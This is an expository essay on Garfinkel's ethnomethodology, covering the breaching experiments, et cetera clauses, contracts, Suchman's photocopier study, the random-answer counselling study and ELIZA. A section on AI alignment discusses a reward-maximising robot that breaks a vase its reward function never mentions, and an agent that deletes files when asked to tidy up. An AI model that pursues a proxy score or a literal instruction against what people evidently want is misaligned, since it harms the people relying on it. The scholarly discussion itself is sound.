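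Much of what the couple said was also deliberately vague. The student explained that his lace had broken "the other day" and that his wife wanted him to see to the loafers "pretty soon". Garfinkel called the things they talked about "specifically vague". These things had no closed list of possible meanings, and they came with a "fringe" of details that the speaker meant to leave open and the listener accepted as open.

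This differs from ordinary ambiguity. If a man says he'll wait at the bank, he may mean a riverbank or a financial bank, and one question will settle which. "Pretty soon" doesn't have two separate meanings to choose between. Taking the loafers in within a week would probably satisfy the wife, but leaving them for a year would not. If the husband replaced them, he might or might not have done what she wanted, and she may never have considered the possibility. She could have named a date, but that would have set a deadline for a job that neither of them thought needed one.

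Garfinkel compared the couple's talk with a way of understanding that, he wrote, people in their everyday affairs "refuse to permit each other" to use. The listener would treat each remark as an entry on a "memory drum", a storage device in early computers. They would look up the remark, find a definite set of possible meanings, and choose one by conditions laid down in advance. A logician checking a proof tries to treat its terms in roughly this way. Garfinkel needed evidence that people would object to such a listener, and the clarification experiment was meant to provide it.

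### The explanation that nobody could finish

In the first chapter of the 1967 book, Garfinkel described pressing his students for a better right-hand column. They had filled in the left side quickly but found the right side much harder, and many asked how much he wanted them to write. He kept demanding more accuracy and clarity, and finally told them to assume that he would know what the parties had talked about only from reading literally what was on the page. The students gave up and complained that the task was impossible.

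The students found that each explanation left them with more to explain. If Garfinkel persuaded a student that a sentence still wasn't clear enough, the student rewrote it and found that the new wording raised further matters to explain. Garfinkel therefore did not take their complaint to be about the amount of work.

In the entry about Dana, a reader who relies only on the words can't tell whether it is remarkable for a four-year-old to reach a parking meter, so the student might add how high the slot is and how tall Dana was last month. The reader may then ask why parents should be pleased that a child has grown, or why a child would want to put the penny in himself. The student could give true answers to these questions too. The couple relied on all of this in some sense, though probably neither of them thought of any of it at the time.

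A later passage in Garfinkel's book, which Suchman (1985) quotes in *Plans and Situated Actions*, suggests that the student may have begun to add to what the couple understood rather than just record it. Garfinkel wrote that when people try to establish the facts of a social situation, the situation is "modified, elaborated, extended" by the attempt itself. In the same way, nobody had asked how tall Dana was until the student tried to write a complete explanation.

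Garfinkel used the students' failure to argue about what common understanding consists of. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. If the couple's common understanding were a stock of propositions that both of them accepted, one of them could in principle write out the whole stock for an outsider. It might take a long time, but each sentence would leave less to write.
2. The account would be complete only if the outsider could tell from the words alone what the couple had meant.
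3. The students had to write in ordinary language, and readers can understand ordinary language only if they already know or assume a good deal about the occasion.
4. An explanation of those words consists of more ordinary words, which need explaining in turn. The outsider therefore never gets an account that he can understand from the words alone.
5. The couple understood each other anyway.

Garfinkel concluded that the couple's common understanding was a shared way of speaking and hearing, not a stock of agreed propositions. The wife could tell that her husband was reporting a small triumph, and he could tell that she was dropping a hint. On this view, explaining what they were talking about requires describing how they were talking. Garfinkel wrote that common understanding is better pictured as an operation than as the overlap between two sets, which is how people often imagine shared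 beliefs.

The right-hand column then looks more like a set of instructions for understanding the left-hand column than a fuller transcript. Such instructions help only someone who already knows how to follow them. Garfinkel thought this was true of any instructions, however carefully written, and that he had in effect asked his students to write instructions that worked without that knowledge.

The argument poses a problem for sociologists, because a researcher who wants to classify the remark about the loafers as a reproach must first hear it as one, in the same way the husband did. Garfinkel complained that his profession had used common sense "as both a topic and a resource" and had seldom studied it for its own sake.

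The first step is probably the weakest, because a stock of propositions could be too large to write out. Anyone who can count knows that six is more than five, that seven is more than five, and so on without end. Nobody could write down all of these facts, but people still know them. The couple might likewise share an endless stock of propositions.

Garfinkel could answer that nobody keeps an endless list in mind. A person who can count has a method for producing facts about numbers when she needs them, and he described what the couple shared as a method. The comparison with counting only partly helps him, because a mathematician can state the rule for getting to the next number in one line. If someone found a comparable rule for producing right-hand columns, the students' task would no longer look impossible. The students didn't find one, but that doesn't prove there isn't one.

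### Whether a finite list would do

A more practical critic could object that nobody needs a complete explanation, because a short list is enough for any particular purpose. Suppose the husband takes his loafers to the repair shop, where the shoemaker writes "black loafers, new heels, Thursday" on a ticket. The shoemaker can do the job without knowing about Dana, the parking meter or the laces. On this objection, the students failed because Garfinkel told them to explain everything to a reader with no purpose in mind, so they had no reason to stop. They would have finished quickly if he had asked them to write down what the shoemaker needed to know.

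The objection is right that explanations normally come to an end. The couple managed with six remarks, and neither felt that anything was missing. It is also right that the students' task became impossible only when Garfinkel asked them to write for a reader who took everything literally. But Garfinkel wanted to know how people understand each other with so few words, and didn't claim that they fail to.

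The best reply to the objection is that the ticket is short because of what the shoemaker already knows. It doesn't mention that both shoes need heels, or that the heels should be the same height. The husband could ask the shoemaker to add these points, but he would have to know that the heights might be worth mentioning and that he needn't ask the shoemaker not to paint the shoes green. He knows this because he, like the shoemaker, knows what people want when they have shoes repaired. A reader who lacked this knowledge and took the ticket as literally as Garfinkel's imagined reader could do everything it says and return one repaired shoe.

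A finite list is therefore enough for someone who can recognise what it is for. This ability isn't an item on the list, since the shoemaker would need it to understand that item. He also needs it for cases the list doesn't cover, which eventually arise under every agreement. If he finds a split in one of the soles, he has to judge whether the customer would want him to mend it, ring first, or leave it alone.

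The critic could still say that the shoemaker's ability consists of many beliefs about shoes and customers. The students' exercise can't rule this out, because it didn't study what goes on in people's heads. But it gives some reason to think that a list of those beliefs would not be enough for someone who had to read it literally. The shoemaker would still have to see which beliefs mattered for the pair of shoes in front of him.

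Philosophers of language have a more flexible idea of a shared stock, which they call common ground. Roughly, it is what the people in a conversation take for granted and assume the others take for granted too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* begins with the simplest way of thinking about common ground, the "container view". On this view, the husband's first remark puts the information that Dana reached the meter into a shared container, and his wife can draw on that information in her next question.

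This deals with part of Garfinkel's point about time, since the contents of the container can change with every remark. The wife's "What for?" is harder to fit in, because her later remark about the loafers changed how her husband could understand the question. A defender of the container could say that the husband went back and revised the earlier entry. But he first had to notice that the remark was related to a question she had asked two lines before, and noticing this is part of what Garfinkel meant by a way of hearing.

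Even if people don't compare lists, they don't constantly misunderstand each other without realising it. In *Conversation Analysis and Socially Shared Cognition*, Emanuel Schegloff argued that this is because the way people organise conversation gives them regular opportunities to notice and repair problems of understanding. Schegloff was one of the founders of conversation analysis, which studies recordings of ordinary talk in close detail. In this field, "repair" means the ways people deal with trouble in hearing, speaking or understanding.

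The wife's question about the record store gave her husband one such opportunity, because it showed him how she had taken his remark. If she had asked what the police wanted with Dana, he would have known that she had misunderstood "picked up" and could have corrected her. They didn't need to establish beforehand that they meant the same things, because they could carry on talking until a reply suggested a misunderstanding.

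In *Repair After Next Turn*, Schegloff treated the problem of mutual understanding as more basic than the problem of order that Parsons had taken over from Hobbes, since people have to share a world before they can fight over it or agree on terms for living in it. He wrote that without some systematic way of holding a world in common, people would have "no conjoint reality at all".

### Insisting on an explanation

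In the clarification experiment, people became furious when asked what they meant. Asking is an obvious way to repair a misunderstanding, and listeners do it many times a day, usually without anyone minding.

The conversation about the flat tire came from this experiment, and Garfinkel's other students questioned their friends and acquaintances in the same way.

In one encounter, a man waved cheerfully at a student and asked, "How are you?" The student asked in what respect, and began listing his health, finances, school work and peace of mind. The man went red. He said he had only been trying to be polite and that, frankly, he didn't give a damn how the student was.

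The student had treated "How are you?" as an incomplete question and offered several ways to complete it. None was right, because the man hadn't been asking about any of those things. When he finally explained himself, he said he had been trying to be polite, which describes what he was doing when he asked the question rather than what the question was about. This fits Garfinkel's claim that people explain what someone was talking about by describing how the person was talking.

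Some people were more patient at first. A student was watching television with her husband when he said that he was tired. She asked whether he was tired physically or mentally, or just bored. "I don't know, I guess physically, mainly," he said. She asked whether his muscles ached or his bones, and he told her not to be so technical. A while later, he said that all these old movies had the same kind of iron bedstead. She asked whether he meant all old movies, some of them, or only the ones he had seen. He told her that she knew what he meant, and when she asked him to be more specific, he told her to drop dead.

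He answered his wife's question about his tiredness, but his "I guess" suggests that he hadn't had any particular kind of tiredness in mind. Her question about old movies also asked him to settle something he had left open. He had presumably not decided whether his remark covered films he had never seen, and he had no reason to, because he was passing the time in front of the television.

Another student questioned his fiancée about the words she was using. For the first minute and a half, she answered as if he had a good reason to ask. Then she began asking why he was questioning her, grew nervous, told him to stop, and covered her face with a magazine. When he asked why she was looking at the magazine, she refused to say anything more.

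Repeated questions would annoy most people, and this may explain much of what happened with the fiancée and the husband on the sofa. It doesn't explain the woman with the flat tire or the man who waved, who both lost their tempers after one question. They may have thought the students were making fun of them, but asking what "flat tire" means is mockery only if the person asking obviously knows. If four-year-old Dana had asked, he would probably have got a patient explanation about air and nails. The adults in the experiment were angry because they thought the students understood and were refusing to act as though they did.

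Sidnell and Raymond (2019), in *Interaction at the Boundaries of a World Known in Common*, examined how "What do you mean?" works in American and Canadian English. They connect the strong reactions it can provoke with people's assumptions about who knows what. In Garfinkel's flat tire example, the woman could assume that another adult in her car pool knew what a flat tire was. The student's question implied either that he didn't know or that she had been unclear, and she had no reason to believe either.

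Garfinkel took the anger as evidence that people feel entitled to be understood without explaining themselves. They speak vaguely and leave things unsaid, but still claim to be talking sensibly. A listener who lets the vagueness pass respects that claim and can expect the same in return. This lets people go about their business "without interference", as Garfinkel put it, since they would get very little done if anyone could stop them and demand a definition.

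One friend defended this right almost explicitly. He had told a student to hurry or they would be late, and the student asked what he meant by "late" and from what point of view. The friend replied that surely he didn't have to explain such a statement. "Everyone understands my statements and you should be no exception!" He was describing what other people did and also telling the student to do the same.

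Garfinkel printed seven excerpts that he described as typical, but he didn't report how often the other person became angry in the twenty-five encounters. The excerpts show that some people claim this right immediately, but not how common the reaction is. They also can't show whether people would react the same way to an AI system that asked what they meant, because everyone who asked the questions was a friend or acquaintance.

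The friendship itself mattered in at least one case. A student and his friend were talking about an overbearing man they both disliked, and the friend said he was sick of the man. When the student asked him to explain his ailment, the friend looked puzzled and said, "What came over you? We never talk this way, do we?" He was holding the student to an agreement about how they talked, although they had presumably never made one.

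## Why rules, contracts and instructions never state all their terms

The friend who protested "We never talk this way, do we?" was holding the student to an agreement they had presumably never discussed. Garfinkel's 1967 book describes another demonstration in which people held students to an unspoken agreement. Each student talked to someone while carrying a hidden recorder. Partway through, the student opened his jacket to show the recorder and said, "See what I have?" After a pause, almost everyone asked what he was going to do with it.

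When one person in a conversation revealed a recorder, the other claimed that the talk had been just between the two of them, although nobody had said it was private. Garfinkel observed that people treated this privacy as an agreement that had been in force all along, even though it had not existed until somebody needed it.

### Et cetera, unless and let it pass

Garfinkel used the term "et cetera clause" for the unstated provision in a rule or agreement that it also covers cases nobody listed, in ways the parties will recognise when those cases arise. He thought every agreement has such a clause, however detailed its wording, and he took the contract as the model case.

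Suppose a man agrees to water his neighbour's plants while she is away, and on the second day he finds water pouring from a pipe under her sink. If he waters the plants and goes home, he has done everything they discussed. She will still feel let down, because she will think the arrangement included keeping an eye on the flat. He would probably admit that it did, though neither would have mentioned it the day before.

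For this reason, Garfinkel denied that people use an agreement mainly to predict each other's behaviour. They also use it when something unexpected has happened and they have to decide whether what someone did fits what they had "really" agreed.

Garfinkel described two related practices, both examples of what he called "ad hocing". People apply a rule *unless* the case makes it pointless, so the neighbour can leave the balcony plants alone if it has rained all week. They also *let it pass* when something doesn't quite fit the rule but is near enough for the purpose. If the neighbour waters the plants on Thursday instead of Wednesday, the owner is unlikely to bring it up.

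Harvey Sacks, who founded conversation analysis with Schegloff and others, made a similar point in his first publication, noting that any description "could be indefinitely extended" (quoted in Burns 2025, *Sacks and Garfinkel, Early On*). A reader can treat the same description as almost complete or as hardly begun. Sacks wanted to know how people still manage with such descriptions. Garfinkel complained that social scientists had paid little attention to the et cetera problem, though it was a matter of "the most abiding and commonplace concern in everyday affairs".

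### Coding the clinic's records

In *What is ethnomethodology?*, Garfinkel (1967) recounts how he came across ad hocing in his own research. He and his colleagues wanted to know how the psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose which applicants to treat. Two graduate students went through 1,582 of the clinic's case folders and entered what they found on a coding sheet, a form with fixed categories. They had explicit instructions for this.

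Researchers usually check such work by giving two coders the same folders and counting how often they agree. Garfinkel also wanted to know how the coders reached the answers they agreed on. He found that they relied on what they knew, or thought they knew, about how the clinic worked.

A folder might contain only notes on an applicant's first interview and a date for a second one. The coder has to record how the applicant's contact with the clinic ended. The applicant might have given up, the clinic might have turned him away, or a busy member of staff might have forgotten to file the later notes. A coder who knows that the clinic always keeps a copy of its rejection letters can rule out a rejection. She can't learn this from the folder or the coding instructions.

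Garfinkel reported that the coders consulted such knowledge most deliberately when they wanted to be sure they had recorded what really happened, whether or not the folder was ambiguous. Even a complete folder consists of notes that staff wrote for each other, so a coder has to know what the staff were doing to tell what a note is evidence of.

This made the study circular. Garfinkel wanted to use the codes to find out how the clinic handled its applicants, but the coders produced those codes using what they already believed about how it did so. Agreement between the coders did not solve this problem, since two people with the same beliefs about the clinic will tend to agree even if those beliefs are wrong.

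Garfinkel thought it was a mistake to treat ad hocing as a problem that better instructions could fix. He compared complaining about it to wanting the walls of a building out of the way to see better what is holding up the roof. In his view, the coders could see what an instruction required for a particular folder only because they knew the clinic.

Some categories seem to need very little of this knowledge. Two coders can copy an applicant's age from a form without knowing how psychiatric clinics work, though they have to trust that the staff wrote it down correctly. Nor does Garfinkel's argument imply that most of the codes were false. The problem was worst for the questions he most wanted to answer, because they were about what the staff had been doing and why.

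### Why another rule doesn't help

The coders' difficulty leads to a general argument about rules. Suppose their instructions are to write "withdrew" if the applicant stopped coming of his own accord. One applicant missed two appointments, phoned to say his car had broken down, and never came back. The coders have to judge whether he stopped of his own accord.

Their supervisor could spare them this by adding a second rule, that two months without contact count as withdrawal. This settles the case of the man with the car. But another folder belongs to a woman who went two months without contact in the summer, when her interviewer was on holiday. The coders have to judge whether the second rule was meant for a case like hers. The supervisor can add a third rule about holidays, but the coders will then need to decide whether a week's illness in mid-August counts as a holiday.

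Each new rule may well be an improvement, but the supervisor can't eliminate judgement by adding rules, because the coders need judgement to apply each one. If they always had to apply another rule first, they would never write anything down. They coded hundreds of folders, so at some point they must have applied a rule without consulting another one. Garfinkel called what they did at that point ad hoc practices.

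The conditions of a generalisation can multiply in the same way. Garfinkel discusses an example from the philosophers Olaf Helmer and Nicholas Rescher, in which a historian makes a general statement about eighteenth-century naval tactics. The statement holds only for ships with the guns of that time. To spell out that condition, the historian would have to describe the guns, which depended on metalworking, which depended on mining. Such conditions often cannot be stated in full, so historians indicate them by naming the place and period.

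In his teaching, Garfinkel used a *New Yorker* cartoon of a cocktail party to make a related point about the rule that one person speaks at a time, which almost everyone follows. Dozens of guests may talk at once without breaking the rule, because it applies within each conversation. As Burns explains, guests have to recognise where one conversation ends and another begins before they can follow it. Groups form and break up all evening, so no list of conversations would stay correct for long.

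Ludwig Wittgenstein had already used a regress of this kind. In *Philosophical Investigations*, he imagined a pupil who has learned to add two and writes the series correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. His teacher can explain what "add two" means, but the pupil could misapply the explanation too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they do from case to case. Garfinkel found this illuminating but unfinished. He wanted an account of how people go on correctly on a particular occasion, and he thought Wittgenstein had left him to find it himself. In a recorded conversation with Sacks, which Burns dates to about 1963 or 1964, Garfinkel said he could see what Wittgenstein meant by a "language game" but couldn't describe how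 he saw it.

### Whether a computer program escapes the regress

A computer program seems to be a counterexample, because it runs without anyone judging how to apply it. The clinic could replace its coders with a program that prints "withdrew" whenever more than sixty days have passed since the last contact. The program would always give the same answer for the same dates, and nobody would have to think about holidays.

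The objection succeeds against the strongest version of Garfinkel's claim, which takes the regress argument to show that every step of every procedure needs a fresh act of judgement. Once people have fixed the symbols and built a machine that works, each step of the program follows from the one before.

But the program moves the judgement to the people who prepare its input and use its output. Somebody still has to enter the date of the last contact, and must decide whether a telephone call from the applicant's mother counts. Somebody also has to notice when the output is absurd. If an applicant died after his first interview, the program will print "withdrew" after sixty days, which a human coder would not have written. A programmer can add a check for deaths, but then, like the supervisor, he is adding rules as cases turn up.

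The rules of chess are also incomplete, even though software can check whether any move is legal and the basic rules for moving the pieces leave almost nothing open. The international chess federation begins its Laws of Chess by saying that they cannot cover every situation that may arise during a game, and it relies on the arbiter's sound judgement for the rest. For example, a player may faint, or a fire alarm may go off while a clock is running. Games interested Garfinkel for this reason. He told Sacks that the most interesting case was one where the rule is already given, because players still have to deal with whatever comes up while they follow it.

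An AI agent also runs on programs, which determine how the computer gets from input to output. But what the person wanted, not the programs, determines whether deleting a folder was a correct way to carry out the request "tidy up my files". In this respect, the agent is in much the same position as the coders.

### What the parties to a contract leave out

People who draw up contracts have strong reasons to be complete, since they may have to go to court over whatever they forget. If they still leave out essential things, carelessness in everyday talk isn't the only reason people leave terms unstated.

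The French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893) that a contract's stated terms depend on terms the parties never state. He was answering Herbert Spencer, who had described modern society as a vast network of free exchanges between individuals. Durkheim replied that not everything in a contract is contractual. People can bind themselves by agreement only because their society already has rules about which agreements are valid and what follows from them. A couple who order a table for delivery on Tuesday don't negotiate over what happens if it burns in the warehouse on Monday night. If buyers and sellers had to settle all such matters, they would seldom trade.

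Some of these background terms could not take effect as written clauses. For example, the parties might add a clause saying that both must keep to the contract, but it would bind only someone who already accepted that a contract's clauses are binding.

Garfinkel knew this argument through his teacher Parsons, who took it from Durkheim. According to Rawls and Turowetz (*Garfinkel's Politics*, 2021), Garfinkel emphasised this side of Parsons's theory and hoped to support it with his own studies. They add that he replaced Parsons's shared values with a commitment to the practices of the situation people are in. For example, two traders who disagree about religion and politics can still do business if each relies on the other to treat a bid as a bid.

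In his 1967 book, Garfinkel extended Durkheim's point. He wrote that people depend on unstated terms to understand a contract as well as to regard it as valid, and that these terms could not all be stated. Durkheim had been concerned mainly with what makes a contract binding. He could point to contract law for much of the answer, and lawyers have written down much of that law.

Lawyers agree that the wording of a contract isn't enough. *Implied Terms*, a text on contract law, gives the example of American builders who order "2 x 4 lumber" and expect pieces that measure 1.5 by 3.5 inches. A supplier who delivered wood of exactly two by four inches would have followed the words but not supplied what the builder ordered. According to an official comment on American sales law, reprinted in the casebook chapter *Performance*, courts should assume that the parties took the customs of their trade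 "for granted when the document was phrased". These customs become part of what the words mean unless the parties carefully exclude them.

When neither the words nor the customs settle a matter, a court can supply a default rule. *Which Promises are Enforced?*, a chapter from another casebook, calls this a central function of contract law, because all contracts are necessarily incomplete. A court can choose the term most people would want in such a contract, or it can try to work out what these two parties would have agreed to if they had bargained over it. The second approach may come closer to what they wanted, but it requires the judge to know a lot about them.

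In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay reported preliminary findings that businessmen often planned their exchanges incompletely and seldom used the law to settle disputes. He found that detailed planning and legal threats were often unnecessary and could do harm, and that businessmen used them when they thought the gains would outweigh the drawbacks.

Shavell (2003), in *On the Writing and the Interpretation of Contracts*, argues that the parties benefit when a court can interpret, correct or add to what they wrote, partly because they can then save effort by writing simpler contracts. They may also overlook something, such as a leap year. This suggests a simpler, economic explanation for the gaps than Garfinkel's. People leave terms out because writing them down takes more effort than it is worth. On this view, contracts could become very nearly complete if drafting them took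 little enough effort.

Garfinkel would expect the gaps to remain even if drafting cost nothing, because the parties would need an et cetera clause to apply the extra terms. Both views predict gaps, so the existence of gaps can't show which view is right. The economic view better explains why a contract for an aircraft is longer than a contract for a haircut, while Garfinkel's explains why even the parties to the longer contract can end up arguing over what its words cover. Both views can be true if drafting costs explain which gaps people leave open and the regress explains why they can't close them all.

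### The contract with an AI system

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the study of incomplete contracts to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as the people concerned want. Designers often train a system with a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour, and the system learns to score highly. The alignment problem arises when the formula differs from what the designer, the user and others affected by the system value.

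They compare writing a reward function to what economists call the principal-agent problem. An employer, the principal, wants a worker, the agent, to serve her interests, but she can't write a contract that specifies the right action in every contingency. Designers can't write a reward function that does this either, for similar reasons. They fail to foresee some situations and can't easily measure some things they care about.

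Economists have studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of the work. If she pays a large bonus for the number of boxes a worker moves and nothing for care, the worker will move many boxes and break some of them. A smaller bonus may work better. A designer who rewards an AI system for whatever is easy to count faces the same choice.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from other AI researchers, in which a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands on the shortest path and the reward function doesn't mention vases, the robot has no reason to go round it. A human worker would go round it, even though his contract doesn't mention vases either, because he knows that his employer would object, that other people would agree with her, and that he might have to pay for the damage. Norms and institutions outside the contract fill the gap for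 the worker, but the robot's reward function has nothing similar to fill its gap unless somebody provides it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose that researchers work on AI that can replicate the way people connect an incomplete contract with this outside structure.

Garfinkel's work supports the analogy in one respect. The coders' supervisor couldn't solve the problem by being more thorough, which is a reason to think that designers won't either. A designer who adds a penalty for broken vases still has to account for the cat asleep by the door, and for a vase the owner has asked the robot to throw away.

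Garfinkel doubted that the material people use to fill gaps could be written down as further terms, which also strains the analogy with contracts. When a court rules on lumber, it supplies a missing term that somebody could write in. If all gaps were like that, engineers could collect society's norms in a large database and attach it to the reward function. But the robot would still have to apply the database to the room in front of it, and this requires the ability that the database was supposed to replace. In the recorder demonstration, the agreement that the conversation was private came into being only when someone revealed the machine, so nobody could have looked it up beforehand.

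These are inferences from sociology to AI, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield can accept much of what follows from them. They want to replicate a set of human cognitive processes, which is closer to Garfinkel's idea of a method than to a list of norms. Garfinkel's argument also does not rule out a machine learning the method. Children learn it without a complete list, mostly from examples and corrections, and an AI system trained on a lot of human writing also has many examples to learn from. Researchers now test directly whether such systems have learned to respect what people leave unsaid.

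The worker in the example also differs from the robot in a way that is harder to remove by training. If he breaks the vase, his employer can demand an explanation and hold him to an agreement they never put into words. Garfinkel thought this accountability was part of how the et cetera clause works, because each party relies on the other to answer for departures from the unstated terms. A designer can lower the robot's score after the vase breaks, but it is doubtful that this puts the robot under an obligation, and it may only make similar accidents less likely.

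### Following instructions

Instructions differ from contracts in that the person following them usually wants them to work. Garfinkel returned to instructions in his later research on "instructed action", his term for what people do when they follow an instruction, as distinct from what the instruction states.

One of his cases was a set of printed directions for assembling a chair. One step may be to attach the left arm to the frame, but left and right depend on which way the frame faces, and the reader may not know which side is the front until he has attached something to it. He tries one arrangement, sees that the holes don't line up, turns the frame over and reads the step again. Although the wording is the same, he now understands what to do.

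When the chair is finished, the directions look like an accurate description of how the builder made it. Garfinkel thought this easily misleads people into supposing that the directions contained the whole procedure and the builder merely carried it out. The finished chair doesn't show the turning over and rereading, although he couldn't have built it without them.

The directions are still useful, since most people would do worse without them. Garfinkel claimed that directions and the work of following them belong together, and that a researcher who reads only the directions knows just half of what happened. *Studies of Work in the Sciences*, a collection that includes his seminars from the 1980s, extends the programme to practices in the natural sciences and mathematics. A laboratory protocol is also a set of instructions, and a chemist who has followed one many times knows things about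 doing so that its author did not write down.

### The photocopier that couldn't hear its users

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, studied what happens when a machine gives instructions and has to detect whether people have followed them. She reported the study in *Plans and Situated Actions*.

Xerox had a large photocopier that new users found hard to operate, and researchers had built a computerised help system for it. The user used a display to describe the job, such as making two-sided copies of a bound document. The system then selected a plan, a sequence of steps for doing the job, and showed the instructions for each step. When it detected that the user had completed a step, it showed the instructions for the next.

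Suchman filmed people using the system for the first time. They worked in pairs and talked to each other about what they were doing, so she could hear much of their reasoning without asking for it. She set out the recordings in four columns: the users' actions that the machine could detect, everything else the users did, what the machine displayed or did, and the designers' reasons for it.

The machine could detect selections on the display and certain physical changes, such as someone pressing the start button or putting a document in place. It could not detect the rest of what the users did, which included much of the work of following the instructions. They read instructions aloud, asked each other what a word referred to, pointed at parts of the machine, and guessed what would happen next.

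This caused two kinds of trouble. One was what Suchman called a false alarm, in which users thought something had gone wrong when it had not. A repeated instruction, for instance, could mean that they should do the same thing with the next page or that their first attempt had failed. The designers had planned for the repetition, but users had only the display to tell them which it meant. Between two people, tone of voice or an added word would usually make that clear.

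In the other kind, the garden path, the users did something wrong that happened to satisfy the system's test for a correct step. The machine then displayed its next instruction, which the users took as confirmation that they had done the step correctly. Nothing signaled the mistake when it would have been easiest to fix, and the users might be several steps past it by the time they noticed.

Suchman argued more generally that a plan is a resource people use while they act, and that it doesn't determine what they do. Someone about to canoe down a set of rapids may plan a route from the bank. Once in the water, she has to respond to the current, and the plan has served its purpose if it put her in a good position to use her skill. The designers had instead assumed that people act by carrying out a plan, and that a machine could therefore recognise what they were doing by matching their actions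 to the plan's steps.

The study covered one machine and its first-time users, and some of the trouble arose because the machine could sense so little. Designers could now give a help system a camera, a microphone and a model that can interpret some of what users say, which would remove many of the false alarms. An AI agent that works through files and messages may also have far more context than the photocopier did, though it still lacks whatever its user said to a colleague in the corridor. Even with more evidence, a system would have to interpret it. If it heard one user say "it did that last time", it would have to work out what "that" referred to and whether the remark was a complaint, much as her partner did.

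## How listeners supply the missing sense, with people and with machines

Suppose two people are at a photocopier and one says "it did that last time". Her partner hears a complaint because he thinks she has decided the machine is faulty. If asked why he thinks so, he would mention things she has said, including this remark. He is using the remark to work out her attitude while relying on that attitude to interpret the remark.

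Garfinkel called this the documentary method of interpretation. A listener treats a remark as a document, or evidence, of an underlying pattern, and uses that supposed pattern to decide what the remark means. Garfinkel took the name from the sociologist Karl Mannheim, who had described a search for one pattern behind many different expressions. In his 1959 congress paper, *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures*, Garfinkel (2019) wrote of the pattern and its evidence, "Each is used to elaborate the other."

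The partner can still change his mind. If she adds that at least the machine is consistent, he may decide that she was reassuring him, but this also changes how he understands the remark he is using as evidence. A nurse who suspects a fever can take a thermometer reading, which doesn't depend on what she suspects. The partner has no such independent check, because how he understands the remark depends on what he thinks of the speaker.

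Garfinkel contrasted this method with the rule of observation, under which a scientist accepts a statement only if someone has observed what it describes. He wrote that sociologists claimed to follow that rule but often accepted a description because it fitted what they already took to be fact. His own coders had done something similar with the clinic's folders.

### Advice from a table of random numbers

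To study the documentary method, Garfinkel gave people answers that followed no pattern. He recruited ten undergraduates by telling them that the Department of Psychiatry was exploring new ways of advising people on personal problems. Each student described a problem over an intercom to a supposed trainee counsellor in the next room, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the student pulled out a plug so that the counsellor couldn't hear, then recorded his thoughts on tape.

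The counsellor was an experimenter reading answers from a list. Garfinkel had drawn up the list beforehand with a table of random numbers, and half the answers were yes and half were no. Students who asked the same number of questions heard the same list of answers.

One student had poor grades in physics and wondered whether to switch to mathematics. The counsellor said no. The student asked whether he could get a physics degree even though it required a course in nuclear physics, which he disliked. The counsellor said yes. The student couldn't see how, since his study habits were horrible. He asked whether he could improve them, and the counsellor again said yes.

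He then tried to find out where he should study. The counsellor said no to studying at home and no to coming to school every night after supper. "He says I shouldn't come to school and study," the student reported, and asked whether he should go to the library on campus. The counsellor said yes. The campus library is at school, but the student wondered only which library to use and whether it would have the references he needed.

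Next he asked whether he could develop habits good enough to get his work done without staying up late, and the counsellor said no. The student asked whether, on the basis of this, the counsellor still believed he could get a physics degree. The counsellor said no, although he had said yes a few minutes before. The student had already dealt with the contradiction in his wording. By saying "still", he acknowledged the earlier yes, and by saying "on the basis of this", he gave the counsellor a reason to change his mind.

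The counsellor then recommended that the student quit school, promised him a commission in the Air Force, and predicted that he would never get a degree in anything. The student knew that a commission normally required a degree, but he recalled that there were exceptions. Afterwards, he said he had felt all along that inventing, the work he wanted to do, didn't need a degree.

Garfinkel printed one other full transcript, from a Jewish student whose father seemed unhappy that he was dating a gentile girl. The first nine answers are the same in both transcripts (no, yes, yes, yes, no, no, yes, no, no), so everything specific in the advice came from the students' own questions. The Jewish student concluded from these answers that he should talk to his father and shouldn't ask the girl to change her religion. The other student concluded that he should study in the library and that he wouldn't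 get his physics degree.

Garfinkel reported that students very commonly credited the counsellor with thoughts they had put into the questions themselves. When an answer seemed incomplete, they waited for later ones to explain it. When two answers clashed, they decided the counsellor had learned more in the meantime, or didn't know enough about the problem. The student with the girlfriend explained surprising answers by saying the counsellor didn't know his father, but also said the counsellor had been completely aware of the situation. All ten were surprised by how much they had contributed to the advice.

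Some students suspected a trick, but fewer tested the suspicion. It faded when an answer made good sense, especially if the answer agreed with what the student already wanted to do. A student who remained suspicious took the answers as evidence of deception, so he was still reading them as signs of a pattern. Garfinkel found that students had great difficulty with the idea that someone had decided the answers without regard to their questions.

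The study had ten students and gives no counts for most of these findings, so it can't show how common each response is. Garfinkel also had no comparison group that received real advice. He asked for a comment after every answer, so the students had to find something to say about each one.

In *EP 2.3*, an essay on computer programs that seem intelligent, Wardrip-Fruin (2008) argues that the illusion lasted only because the counsellor could say so little. He thinks that if the answers had come at random from a magic 8-ball, a toy with a small set of stock predictions, almost any long conversation would have included too many inappropriate answers. He doesn't report a test of this, and the physics student did carry on despite a flat contradiction. But a reply such as "ask again later" has some content of its own that may not fit the question, whereas a bare "no" takes its whole content from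 the question.

### One half of a conversation

A few years later, the computer program ELIZA put many people in roughly the position of Garfinkel's students. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote it between 1964 and 1966. The program searched what a user typed for keywords and inserted them into prepared sentences. Its best-known set of rules, the DOCTOR script, imitated a therapist who mostly turns patients' statements into questions. In *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) gives the example of a user who typed "I am unhappy" and was asked whether coming here would help the user not to be unhappy. If the program found no keyword, it could print "Please go on", which such a therapist might reasonably say.

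Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA partly to show how superficial conversation between people and machines was. He was surprised that even office staff who knew it was a program wanted time alone with it. He described the effect as "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

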